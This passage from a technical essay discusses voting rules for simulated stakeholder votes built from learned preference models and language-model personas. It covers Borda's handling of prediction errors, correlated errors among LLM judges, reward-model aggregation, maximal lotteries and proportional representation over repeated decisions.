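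When every voter started from the same order, Borda made no mistakes if φ was 0.3 or below. The table shows how often it swapped the pairs with the closest true scores at higher values of φ. The middle column gives the share of all pairs in a 40-option list that a typical prediction orders correctly at each φ. The swap rates are approximate because Kahng and colleagues report them as graphs.

| φ | Pairs in the right order | Swaps among the closest pairs |
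|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 40% |

The charity's measured accuracy of 83% to 90% corresponds to the rows for 0.7 and 0.8, where Borda's order for the closest pairs was only somewhat better than chance. But at every level of error, the swap rate fell quickly as the gap between the true scores grew. In practice, as the theorem also implies, Borda reliably separates good options from poor ones but is much less reliable at ordering near-ties.

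Swap rates rise with φ partly because the predictions get worse. The simulation also uses φ to generate the voters' true rankings, so a higher value makes the voters disagree more and leaves more options nearly tied. When half of the voters started from the reversed order, near-ties were common, and the closest pairs swapped about 40% of the time even with φ at 0.4. Kahng and colleagues found that swaps depended on the size of the gap between two options, not on how the true rankings were generated.

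The simulation used only the Borda count, so it doesn't show how much better or worse a pairwise-majority rule would have done on the same rankings. It also can't show whether real errors follow the Mallows model, because it used that model to generate its errors.

### If some voters are harder to predict

Both theorems use a single φ for all voters. Suppose instead that 60 people want A and 40 want B, and that the models correctly predict the preferences of 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. The expected predicted vote for A is 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2 = 44, so B wins. Borda gives the same result because it is equivalent to a majority vote when there are two options. A larger population in the same proportions would make the wrong result more certain.

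In a choice between two options, a voter whose model is right with probability p adds a net 2p − 1 votes to their own side on average. At the food charity, the learned models of the staff were 92% accurate on the test questions, which gives 0.84 of a vote. The models of the five volunteers who took the test averaged 77%, which gives 0.54 of a vote. Even with equal official weights, a volunteer would have had about two-thirds as much influence as an employee.

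A designer could correct for this by dividing each vote by 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy of the voter's model. One volunteer's model was 56% accurate, so the correction would multiply that volunteer's vote, and any errors in it, by about eight. Collecting more answers from people who are hard to predict is safer.

### Errors that more voters don't remove

Suppose every model places one pantry two ranks too low, perhaps because none of them includes the fact that it opens late. Then

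average predicted score = average true score − 2 + average of the remaining errors.

Adding voters shrinks the last term but doesn't change the −2. The pantry loses two points on average whether there are ten voters or 10,000. A pairwise-majority rule has the same problem, because every voter who truly ranks the pantry one or two places above a rival is now counted as preferring the rival. Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one rule to the other when the errors are in the same direction.

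Errors can also be partly shared, when several models tend to go wrong on the same option but not always the same way. If each voter's error has a standard deviation of σ places and any two voters' errors have correlation r, the standard deviation of the average is

σ · √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

The table shows the typical error in an option's average score when σ is six ranks, alongside the constant loss from a shared bias of two ranks.

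| Voters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Every model two ranks too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2 |

Going from ten voters to 1,000 makes the average score ten times more precise if the voters' errors are independent, but barely more precise if the errors have a correlation of 0.4.

Training a separate model on each person's answers should keep the correlation between the models' errors low, since the models learn from different data. The correlation won't reach zero if the models all use the same factors and the same linear form, as they did at the food charity. Neither Kahng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report how strongly those models' errors were correlated.

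### Voters that share a language model

Personas played by one language model have much more in common than separately trained models do. If the model is wrong about how people feel about bus fares, every persona may make the same mistake. Most measurements of shared errors so far come from panels of language models that judge questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture, so using better models doesn't necessarily make the votes more independent.

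Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of effective votes, which is how many independent voters would carry the same information:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli had nine models from seven developers answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. A comparable figure for the human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors overlap too, but less. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found about two effective votes among 32 models, so a larger panel hardly helps either.

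Changing the prompt adds less independence than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Under the formula, a panel from one family would never exceed 1.9 effective votes, and a panel with each judge from a different family would never exceed 2.9, however many judges were added.

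A persona is mostly a change of prompt, so personas should be closer to the first kind. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked 31 personas which of two stories was more like a third. The personas were 18 experts, such as a postcolonial critic, and 13 everyday characters, such as a taxi driver. With one language model, Qwen3 14B, a single persona was right about 69% of the time and a majority vote of all 31 was right about 74% of the time. Thirty-one independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 99%. The experts were slightly less accurate than the everyday characters, but their errors overlapped less, so they gained more from voting.

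Assigning different roles can sometimes make a model's errors less alike. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert who checked claims against evidence. Across six datasets, the correlation between two personas' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98. The sceptic's mistakes were fairly distinct on some of the harder datasets, while the advocate and the expert made very similar mistakes on most of them. The personas read one another's arguments before their final verdicts, which may have raised the correlations. Still, when Ji rewrote their instructions in seven ways, 49 of 120 test questions were answered wrongly under every version.

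| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 21 model and prompt combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 18 expert personas (Upravitelev and colleagues) | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 13 everyday personas (Upravitelev and colleagues) | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Three personas on one model (Ji) | 0.67 | 1.3 |

The effective votes in the last three rows come from putting the published correlations into Kohli's formula. None of these figures applies directly to a simulated vote, because judges of a factual question all aim at the same answer, whereas personas of a driver and a bus passenger are supposed to disagree. For a simulated vote, it matters whether the personas err in the same direction, with each persona's error measured against the views of the stakeholder it simulates.

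### Evidence from predicted preferences

In elections, researchers can check predictions directly by comparing each predicted vote with the vote the person reported. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) did this in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* for respondents to a large American survey in 2012, 2016 and 2020. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B each person's age, education, ideology and other details and asked how that person had voted. For 2020, both models' predictions matched the reported vote about 85% of the time.

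In the three elections, Claude still put the Democratic share 8.5 to 10.6 points too low among men and 3.3 to 8.6 points too high among women. Its predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one. Errors within each group are shared and biased, which breaks two of the theorem's assumptions.

Claude's error for the whole electorate never exceeded 3.1 points, partly because its errors for men and women offset each other. The size of this offset depends on the group weights. In 2020 the errors in Democratic support were −10.6 points for men and +3.5 for women, so a system that gave men 80% of the vote would understate Democratic support by almost eight points. A designer who reweights the groups by responsibility or stake may therefore expose a bias that did not show in the overall total.

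Repeating a question and combining the answers doesn't make the predictions more accurate. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and taking the majority answer left the largest errors for racial and ethnic groups essentially unchanged in every election. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found the same with about 8,000 personas answering survey questions. The average error was between 13.7 and 13.8 percentage points in each of three complete runs, and 13.7 after averaging each persona's three answers.

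Instructions to be fair can increase bias. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its largest error for a racial group in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That error was for Native Americans, and the sample included only 89 of them. Leaving gender out of the profiles worked better, cutting the largest error for men and women by 42%. But leaving out race made the average error for racial groups more than 40% larger, so no simple rule about which details to include would have fixed both problems.

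Making personas more varied may not break up their shared errors. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared personas with real respondents to three American surveys and found that the personas followed party lines much more closely. Depending on the model and survey, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in real respondents' answers, and the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest commercial model tested, was the most extreme. If personas vote the party line, predicted votes for people who depart from it will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

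Raising the randomness setting, asking for diversity or adding life stories weakened these patterns, but mainly by making each persona less consistent. On one model, personas with these changes were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. In a simulated vote, these changes would replace some of the shared error with random error, which is an improvement if there are many voters. The average prediction for a group would get closer to the truth only if the added randomness happened to shift it in that direction.

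Bang and colleagues instead give every persona fixed traits, such as how closely it follows politics and where it disagrees with its party. With consistency held equal, these personas reproduced the real pattern of opinions better than six other kinds did, on all three surveys and both of the open models they tested. But the method draws the disagreements at random, so it makes the population more realistic without predicting which individuals disagree with their party. It also adjusts the answers to each question until they match survey totals from real people. A designer has no such totals for a new decision unless somebody surveys people about it first.

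## Alternatives to Borda and what each gives up

The Borda count handles independent prediction errors well, but it would have faults even if every prediction were right. A designer could instead average the models, pool everyone's answers, follow head-to-head majorities or draw the winner by a weighted lottery. Each of these methods avoids some of Borda's faults but has others.

### Borda's faults with perfect predictions

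In the earlier five-voter example, three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Borda elects B, even though a majority put A first.

Adding a near-copy of an option can change the Borda winner, as the same profile shows. B wins only because C is on the list. Every voter ranks C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse version of B, so the two voters who prefer B rank A two places below it instead of one. A's supporters could respond by adding A′, a near-copy of A. If every voter ranks A′ directly below A, A wins again, by 11 points to B's 9.

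If a language model generates twenty candidate responses for a simulated vote, many will be rewordings of each other, and the Borda winner will depend partly on how many versions of each answer the model happened to produce. A designer can merge near-duplicates before the vote, but then has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as one.

Borda also rewards lying. If the three voters who prefer A falsely put B last, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. The other two voters may anticipate this and put C first, because they prefer C to A. C then wins with 7 points, although all five voters prefer B to C.

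### Lying to a simulated voter

In a simulated vote, people would have to lie earlier, while training their models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) warns that people who compare responses for language-model training have the same incentive to misreport. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds that such systems must also guard against people who vote several times.

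As Lee and colleagues argued about the food charity, lying is harder when nobody knows which decisions will come up. Someone answering example questions can only distort the weight their model gives each feature. If a pantry director tries to hurt one rival by pretending not to care about poverty, every other pantry in a poor area will also score lower in the director's model, including some the director would want to help.

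This protection comes from the training process, so it would be just as strong with another voting rule. Tanugula and colleagues are therefore wrong to credit weighted Borda with making Lark robust to strategic manipulation. Changing the rule wouldn't remove the problem either, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, every rule without an element of chance is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards lying. A rule that uses chance can avoid rewarding lying, but if it must also never pick an option when everyone prefers some other one, it has to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. Such a rule would never choose a compromise that everyone ranks second.

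### Averaging the models

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged their models because a car in an emergency has no time to run a separate model for each voter. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people.

The theorem that most voting rules agree depends on treating the averaged model as an electorate. Because the model includes random noise, it can produce any ranking, and the probability of each ranking serves as the share of voters who hold it. If A has a higher average score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. To elect B and not A, a rule would have to treat the options unequally or penalize A for its extra support. Common rules do neither, so the Borda count, plurality (which counts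 first places) and the Copeland rule (which counts head-to-head wins) all elect the option with the highest average score, at least as a joint winner. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* finds that many rules also agree under other definitions of one option dominating another.

The theorem doesn't show that the rules would agree on the rankings of the 1.3 million people, because its electorate consists of random variations on one average person. Averaging removes the real disagreements before any voting rule is applied.

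Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging changed outcomes by comparing the averaged model's choices with the results of a Borda vote among rankings sampled from the individual models. Over 3,000 test cases, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. For these dilemmas, averaging was a good substitute for a Borda vote and required far less computation.

But both sides of the comparison used the same individual models, which were probably poor because each had 23 weights and visitors answered only about 14 questions each. In a simulation with 20 weights and 20 voters, models trained on 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for 100 answers. Some of the errors should cancel across more than a million people, but errors that the models share would remain.

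Averaging the models' scores avoids the near-copy problem. An option's average score depends only on its own features, so adding option C can't change the order of A and B. Averaging also respects unanimity, because if every model scores A above B, A also has the higher average.

The drawback of averaging is that people with larger weights have more influence, and weights are easy to inflate. If someone always chooses the nearer recipient, the best-fitting weight on distance has no upper limit unless the designer sets one. Someone who knew this could gain influence by answering more rigidly than they feel. Averaging can also leave a minority with little influence on the result.

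### Why a pooled reward model follows Borda

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model trained by the standard method ranks responses in Borda order under ideal conditions. The method gives each response a score r and predicts that response a beats response c with probability σ(r(a) − r(c)), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a score difference into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible.

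The key step is to ask what happens when one score, r(a), changes slightly. The effect on the error from each comparison is proportional to the predicted chance that a wins minus the share of times a actually wins. At the best fit these effects must cancel, so for every response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where p(a, c) is the share of voters who prefer a to c, and both sums cover every other response c. The right-hand side is a's Borda score divided by the number of voters. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores, so ordering the responses by r gives the Borda order.

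The equation only requires the totals to match, so individual predictions can be far off. For the five-voter example, the best fit is as follows:

| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

A's two figures add up to 120% in both columns, as the equation requires, but the model wrongly predicts that B usually beats A. Since each response has only one score, the model can't fit all three comparisons, and it underestimates A against B by as much as it overestimates A against C.

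The proof assumes unlimited data, unrestricted scores, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. The last condition is easy to break. In the example, if voters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, the best-fitting model puts A first. Whoever chooses which pairs annotators see can therefore change the collective ranking without changing anyone's preferences.

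Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which Borda passes over the option that wins every head-to-head vote and has the highest average value. In it, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values option c at 2. Option a beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, and its average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for b. But b gets 40% of the vote against a and 90% against c, so its average win rate is 65% to a's 60%, and a pooled model would put b first.

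No method can fix this in general using comparisons alone. Suppose that in one case half of the voters gain 3 from an option and the other half lose 1, and in another case half gain 1 and the other half lose 3. Voters would split evenly on the option both times, but it does good on average in the first case and harm in the second. Measuring how much people care requires a different kind of question.

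A developer can at least find out where pooling hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others judged how harmless they were. An ordinary reward model trained on all the ratings scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Comparing responses by the bottom of their ranges cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions. That version picked the more helpful response 66.2% of the time, two percentage points below the ordinary model.

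Scoring by the bottom of the range is itself a rule for combining preferences, since it lets strong objections outweigh broad approval. This makes sense for dangerous answers, but in a dispute over where to build a bus lane, it would favour the plan that provoked the fewest strong objections.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

As mentioned earlier, a linear reward model (one whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features) can rank an option below one that every voter likes less, which Borda never does. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test such models against two standards:

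- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one option to another, so must the collective ranking.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order that the model is able to produce, the model must produce it.

They prove that the usual training method fails both, as does a wide family of similar methods. The proof assumes the method has every voter's complete ranking, so the failure doesn't come from scarce data.

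A small example, loosely based on their proof, shows how this happens. Four responses each have two features. For 60% of voters, a response's score is its first feature plus four times its second. The other 40% dislike the first feature and ignore the second.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score for 60% of voters | Score for 40% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 402 | 200 | 1,202 | −402 |
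| X | 202 | 200 | 1,002 | −202 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, but a pooled linear model trained on all the comparisons ranks Y higher. The best fit gives feature 1 about 1.45 times the weight of feature 2, so Y scores 2.9 and Z scores 1 in units of feature 2's weight. Y and Z are so similar that the unanimous vote between them barely affects the weights, which depend almost entirely on comparisons between very different responses. Averaging separately trained linear models can't produce this error.

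Ge and colleagues first tried training only on which option the majority prefers in each pair. This restores majority consistency, but they proved that no linear rule using only that information can guarantee Pareto optimality. They then constructed a rule that meets both standards. It allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it selects the rankings whose first-place option has the most head-to-head wins, then narrows them by second place in the same way, and so on.

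These results are theoretical, as Ge and colleagues stress, and don't show how often real reward models contradict a preference that every voter shares. A large reward model can learn new features during training, which gives it more freedom than the proof allows. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since found the same failures. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines the two standards when each voter has compared only some of the pairs, which is closer to how developers collect data.

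### Following head-to-head majorities

A designer who thinks A should win the five-voter example can use a pairwise-majority rule. All such rules elect an option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. When the majorities form a cycle, the rules differ:

- Copeland ranks options by how many others they beat.
- Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle.
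- The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance from the voters' rankings.

Copeland and ranked pairs also differ in how they handle near-copies of an option. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that all three tie under Copeland with one win each. Adding a near-copy of B, ranked directly below B on every ballot, gives A and B a second win each and drops C out of the tie. Ranked pairs doesn't have this problem, which makes it the better choice if a language model generates the options, since some may be near-copies.

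Pairwise-majority rules handle prediction errors less well than Borda, and they can also give a voter a worse result for voting than for abstaining. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and enough voters, this will sometimes happen under any rule that always elects the head-to-head winner and never uses chance. In a simulated vote, adding an accurate model of a tenant could therefore change the winner to an option the tenant likes less. This can't happen under Borda, because a new ballot that ranks x above y always improves x's total relative to y's. The difference may matter to an organisation that has to persuade people to spend hours training their models.

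### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of winning, chosen so that no other option would beat the lottery's pick on average. If M(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a, the probabilities π must satisfy

Σ π(a) · M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b,

where the sum covers every option a. If one option beats all the others head to head, it gets a probability of 1, so the method involves chance only when no such option exists.

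In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Borda elects C, which the lottery picks least often. Against C, the lottery's pick loses by seven votes when it is A and wins by three when it is B, so its expected margin is zero.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose training language models to produce maximal lotteries. Under this approach, near-copies of a response don't distort the result, and joining the vote never hurts a voter. They also cite a proof that, among methods that may choose at random, it is the only one that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions. Developers could use an existing family of training methods with nearly the same goal, Nash learning from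 human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any competing model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

They tested this by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour. For each test, they drew 2,048 comparisons from an invented population and trained one copy with a reward model and another with a method from the Nash family. The colours in the table have new letters to match the five-voter example.

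| Population | Trained with a reward model | Trained towards a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Five-voter example | B almost always | A almost always |
| The same voters without C | A almost always | A almost always |
| Three voters in a perfect cycle | One colour almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory, which is useful because training doesn't always reach its mathematical target. But the test used one question with three possible answers, so it doesn't show how the method would handle long responses to millions of prompts, where almost no pair of responses has a direct comparison.

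Prediction errors are still a problem, because the lottery also depends on head-to-head results. In the earlier example with 55 voters on one side and 45 on the other, the lottery would pick x with probability 1 under the true rankings, but y with probability 1 under the expected predicted rankings.

People may also object to the randomness. A lottery between pantries is easy to defend if there will be thousands of donations, because each pantry's share will probably be close to its assigned probability. It is harder to explain to a patient why a random draw gave someone else the only kidney. A chatbot that gives different answers to the same question might seem unreliable, although when majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer a different answer to any that it gives. If staff can repeat a draw until they like the result, they are choosing the outcome themselves, so the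 designer needs to record each draw.

### When nobody names the rule

Many people will ask a language model to settle a disagreement without naming a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studied what three models do in that situation. In each case, two users had rated five options, and the model had to recommend one for both.

The main tests used 1,200 cases in which two reasonable rules chose different options. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case the ratings were:

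| User | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, 10, but the first user would hate it. D totals 8, with a 4 from each user. Borda, which Du didn't test, would choose D if tied options split their points.

When users didn't say who should choose the method for combining the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a single option in 93.3% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.9%. When a user told the models not to choose the method, they almost never recommended an option. They explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to pick. When a user told them to choose a method, they always recommended an option.

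The models could follow either rule perfectly when told which to use, with no mistakes in 1,500 trials. But they differed widely in what they did without one. This table shows how often their recommendations had the highest total:

| Model | Invented ratings, nobody named to choose | Invented ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, nobody named to choose | Film ratings, model told to choose |
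|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the second rule. The film ratings came from real users of a film website, who had rated the films separately rather than choosing one to watch together. In a test on 250 of the invented cases, repeating the same prompt changed the recommended option 8% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude.

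The study covers only pairs of users with numerical ratings, so it doesn't show what a model would do with hundreds of rankings. Still, it is good evidence that telling a model to "choose fairly" doesn't determine which rule it uses, and that the rule may vary with the model, the kind of ratings and even the run. As with group weights, the fix is to set the rule in advance and have ordinary code apply it.

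### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on what the designer most needs to avoid. Borda suits a long list of options and separately trained models with moderate accuracy, especially if the designer has merged near-identical options and a person makes the final choice from a shortlist. Ranked pairs is better if predictions are accurate and people would see overruling a majority as illegitimate. A maximal lottery has the same strengths and makes most sense for frequent, low-stakes decisions. Averaging is mainly for decisions that must be almost instant. A designer can first test two or three rules on past cases. If they nearly always give the same result, the choice hardly matters.

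A "no" in the table means the method can fail, not that it usually does. Under all of these methods, people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

| Method | Always elects a majority's first choice | Adding a near-copy can't make a different option win | Always respects unanimous preferences | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes | The winner depends on which other options are on the list |
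| Copeland | Yes | No | Yes | Frequent ties, and prediction errors can reverse a majority |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prediction errors can reverse a majority, and voting can backfire |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prediction errors can reverse a majority, and cycles lead to a random winner |
| Averaged linear models | No | Yes | Yes | People with larger weights have more influence |
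| Pooled reward model that can give any score | No | No | Yes, if voters compare every pair equally often | The order depends on how often voters compare each pair |
| Pooled linear reward model | No | No | No | It can rank an option below one that everybody likes less |

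## Treating minorities fairly over repeated decisions

A voting rule that is acceptable for one decision can be unfair over a thousand. If 60% of voters prefer one kind of option and 40% prefer another, few people would object to the majority winning a single vote. But the models in a simulated vote stay the same until somebody retrains them, so the same 40% loses every time a similar question comes up. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* points out that if just 51% of voters always share one opinion, ordinary voting gives them every decision.

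In politics, people change their minds, form new alliances and trade support on one issue for support on another. Simulated stakeholders do none of this, so a minority that loses on the first day has no way to start winning.

Adjusting the group weights doesn't help much either. If two groups always want opposite things, the group with more than half of the weight wins every decision. Raising the other group's weight from 49% to 51% just makes that group win every decision instead.

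### What proportionality requires

Proportionality is the requirement that a group with a given share of the vote agrees with at least that share of the collective ranking's pairwise orderings. A ranking of m options orders m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If voters with the same ranking hold a share α of the vote, the collective ranking must agree with theirs on at least

⌊α · m(m − 1)/2⌋

pairs, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the version that Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, uses for a single ranking. Over many decisions, a designer can drop the rounding and require the average agreement to be at least α.

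Suppose 60% of voters rank four options A, B, C, D and the other 40% rank them D, C, B, A. There are six pairs, so the majority should agree with at least three of them (3.6 rounded down) and the minority with at least two (2.4 rounded down). The average Borda scores are:

| Option | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
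| C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

Borda returns the majority's ranking, A, B, C, D, so the minority disagrees with the order of all six pairs. A pairwise-majority rule gives the same result. According to Lederer, most standard rules would do this even if the split were 51 to 49.

A ranking can meet the requirement even if the minority loses every dispute, because the requirement also counts the pairs on which everybody agrees. If the 40% ranked the options B, A, D, C instead, the two groups would disagree only about A against B and C against D. The majority's ranking would then agree with the minority's on four of the six pairs, twice as many as proportionality requires, although the minority had lost both disputes. Only the disputed pairs show whether a minority ever gets its way.

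### Averaged models give minorities less than their share

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, looked at disputed cases under parameter averaging, which Noothigattu and colleagues had used to make decisions quickly. They consider two groups whose members all have the same weights, scaled so that every person's list of weights has a length of 1. The options are random, with every direction equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that two people order a random pair in the same way depends only on the angle between their weights:

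agreement = 1 − angle/180°.

People with identical weights always agree, people with weights at right angles agree half the time, and people with opposite weights never agree.

Feffer and colleagues found that averaging gives the minority less than its share of the disputes, even if everyone is honest. The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. For a minority of 40%, their formula gives these results:

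| Angle between the groups | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 39% |
| 90° | 37% |
| 120° | 34% |
| 150° | 26% |
| 170° | 11% |
| 180° | 0% |

Averaging people's weights works tolerably when they mostly agree but fails when minorities most need protection. If 60% of people hold one set of weights and 40% hold the exact opposite, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights. A ranking depends only on the direction of the weights, so even a narrow majority gets the ranking it would get if it were the whole population.

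The majority can make this worse by lying. Suppose the majority cares only about sending food to nearby pantries and the 40% minority cares only about need. If everyone is honest, the averaged model has a weight of 0.6 on closeness and 0.4 on need, and the minority wins 37% of disputes. But the majority could pretend that need counts against a pantry by reporting weights of about 0.75 for closeness and −0.67 for need. The averaged weight on need is then 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4, which is about zero. The majority then wins every dispute, and the minority can't improve its position by changing its own report.

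Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. If the groups' reports are such that neither group could gain by changing its report alone, the majority wins every dispute. Such a pair of reports may not exist when the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views. For a minority of 40%, there is none once the angle reaches about 138°.

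These results about lying assume that people know roughly what everyone else will report and can report any weights they like, but the food charity's participants could only answer example questions. The result for honest voters is more worrying because it can apply even when nobody lies. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real groups are less uniform than the two in the model, but they don't expect the problem to disappear when members of a group differ.

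Feffer and colleagues also consider two replacements. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but with two uniform groups the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority never wins a dispute. Using the weights of one person picked at random also removes the incentive to lie, and it is proportional on average. If the designer draws only once, however, the minority has a 40% chance of deciding every dispute and otherwise decides none. A new draw for each decision would spread the wins more evenly, but it would leave every individual outcome to chance. Feffer and colleagues don't think a better formula alone can settle deep conflicts over values, so they also call for ways to let the groups debate and negotiate.

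### Keeping account of who has already won

A rule that takes earlier results into account can share out decisions without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* studies several such rules, in which each voter approves one or more options in each round. One of them, Sequential Phragmén, treats each decision as a load that the winning option's supporters split. It picks the option whose supporters would have the smallest accumulated loads after the new one is added.

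For example, suppose 60 voters always want one type of option and 40 always want another, and the group that wins a decision uses up 100 points, split equally among its members. Each win uses up 1.67 points per member of the larger group and 2.50 per member of the smaller group.

| Decision | Total per person if the 60 win | Total per person if the 40 win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.50 | The 60 |
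| 2 | 3.33 | 2.50 | The 40 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.00 | The 60 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | A tie, which goes to the 60 here |
| 5 | 6.67 | 5.00 | The 40 |

After five decisions, the larger group has won three and the smaller group two, and the pattern then repeats. The rule does this without any information about which voters belong to which group. The paper proves that a group whose members always want the same thing gets at least its share of the decisions, apart from rounding. If the members agree in only some rounds, the guarantee shrinks in proportion, so a group of 40% of voters who agree in half of the rounds should get about 20% of all decisions.

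The paper's other two rules give stronger guarantees to groups whose members have overlapping but not identical wishes, but they need more information. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a fixed budget to spend on decisions, so it requires the number of decisions in advance. Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's preferences about all of the decisions in advance. It gives a voter one point for the first decision they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, then picks the set of decisions with the highest total. A charity that hears about donations one at a time could use Sequential Phragmén straight away, but could use Proportional Approval Voting only if it held back the donations and allocated them together.

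Sharing decisions in this way lowers average satisfaction when the groups are completely opposed. In the 60/40 example, the average voter approves of 60% of the decisions if the majority always wins, but only 52% if the groups win in proportion to their size (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The drop may be much smaller in practice, because voters agree about many things. The paper reran votes from elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado, treating each ballot's contests and yes/no questions as a series of decisions. Proportional Approval Voting made voters' satisfaction more equal than picking the most popular option each time, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

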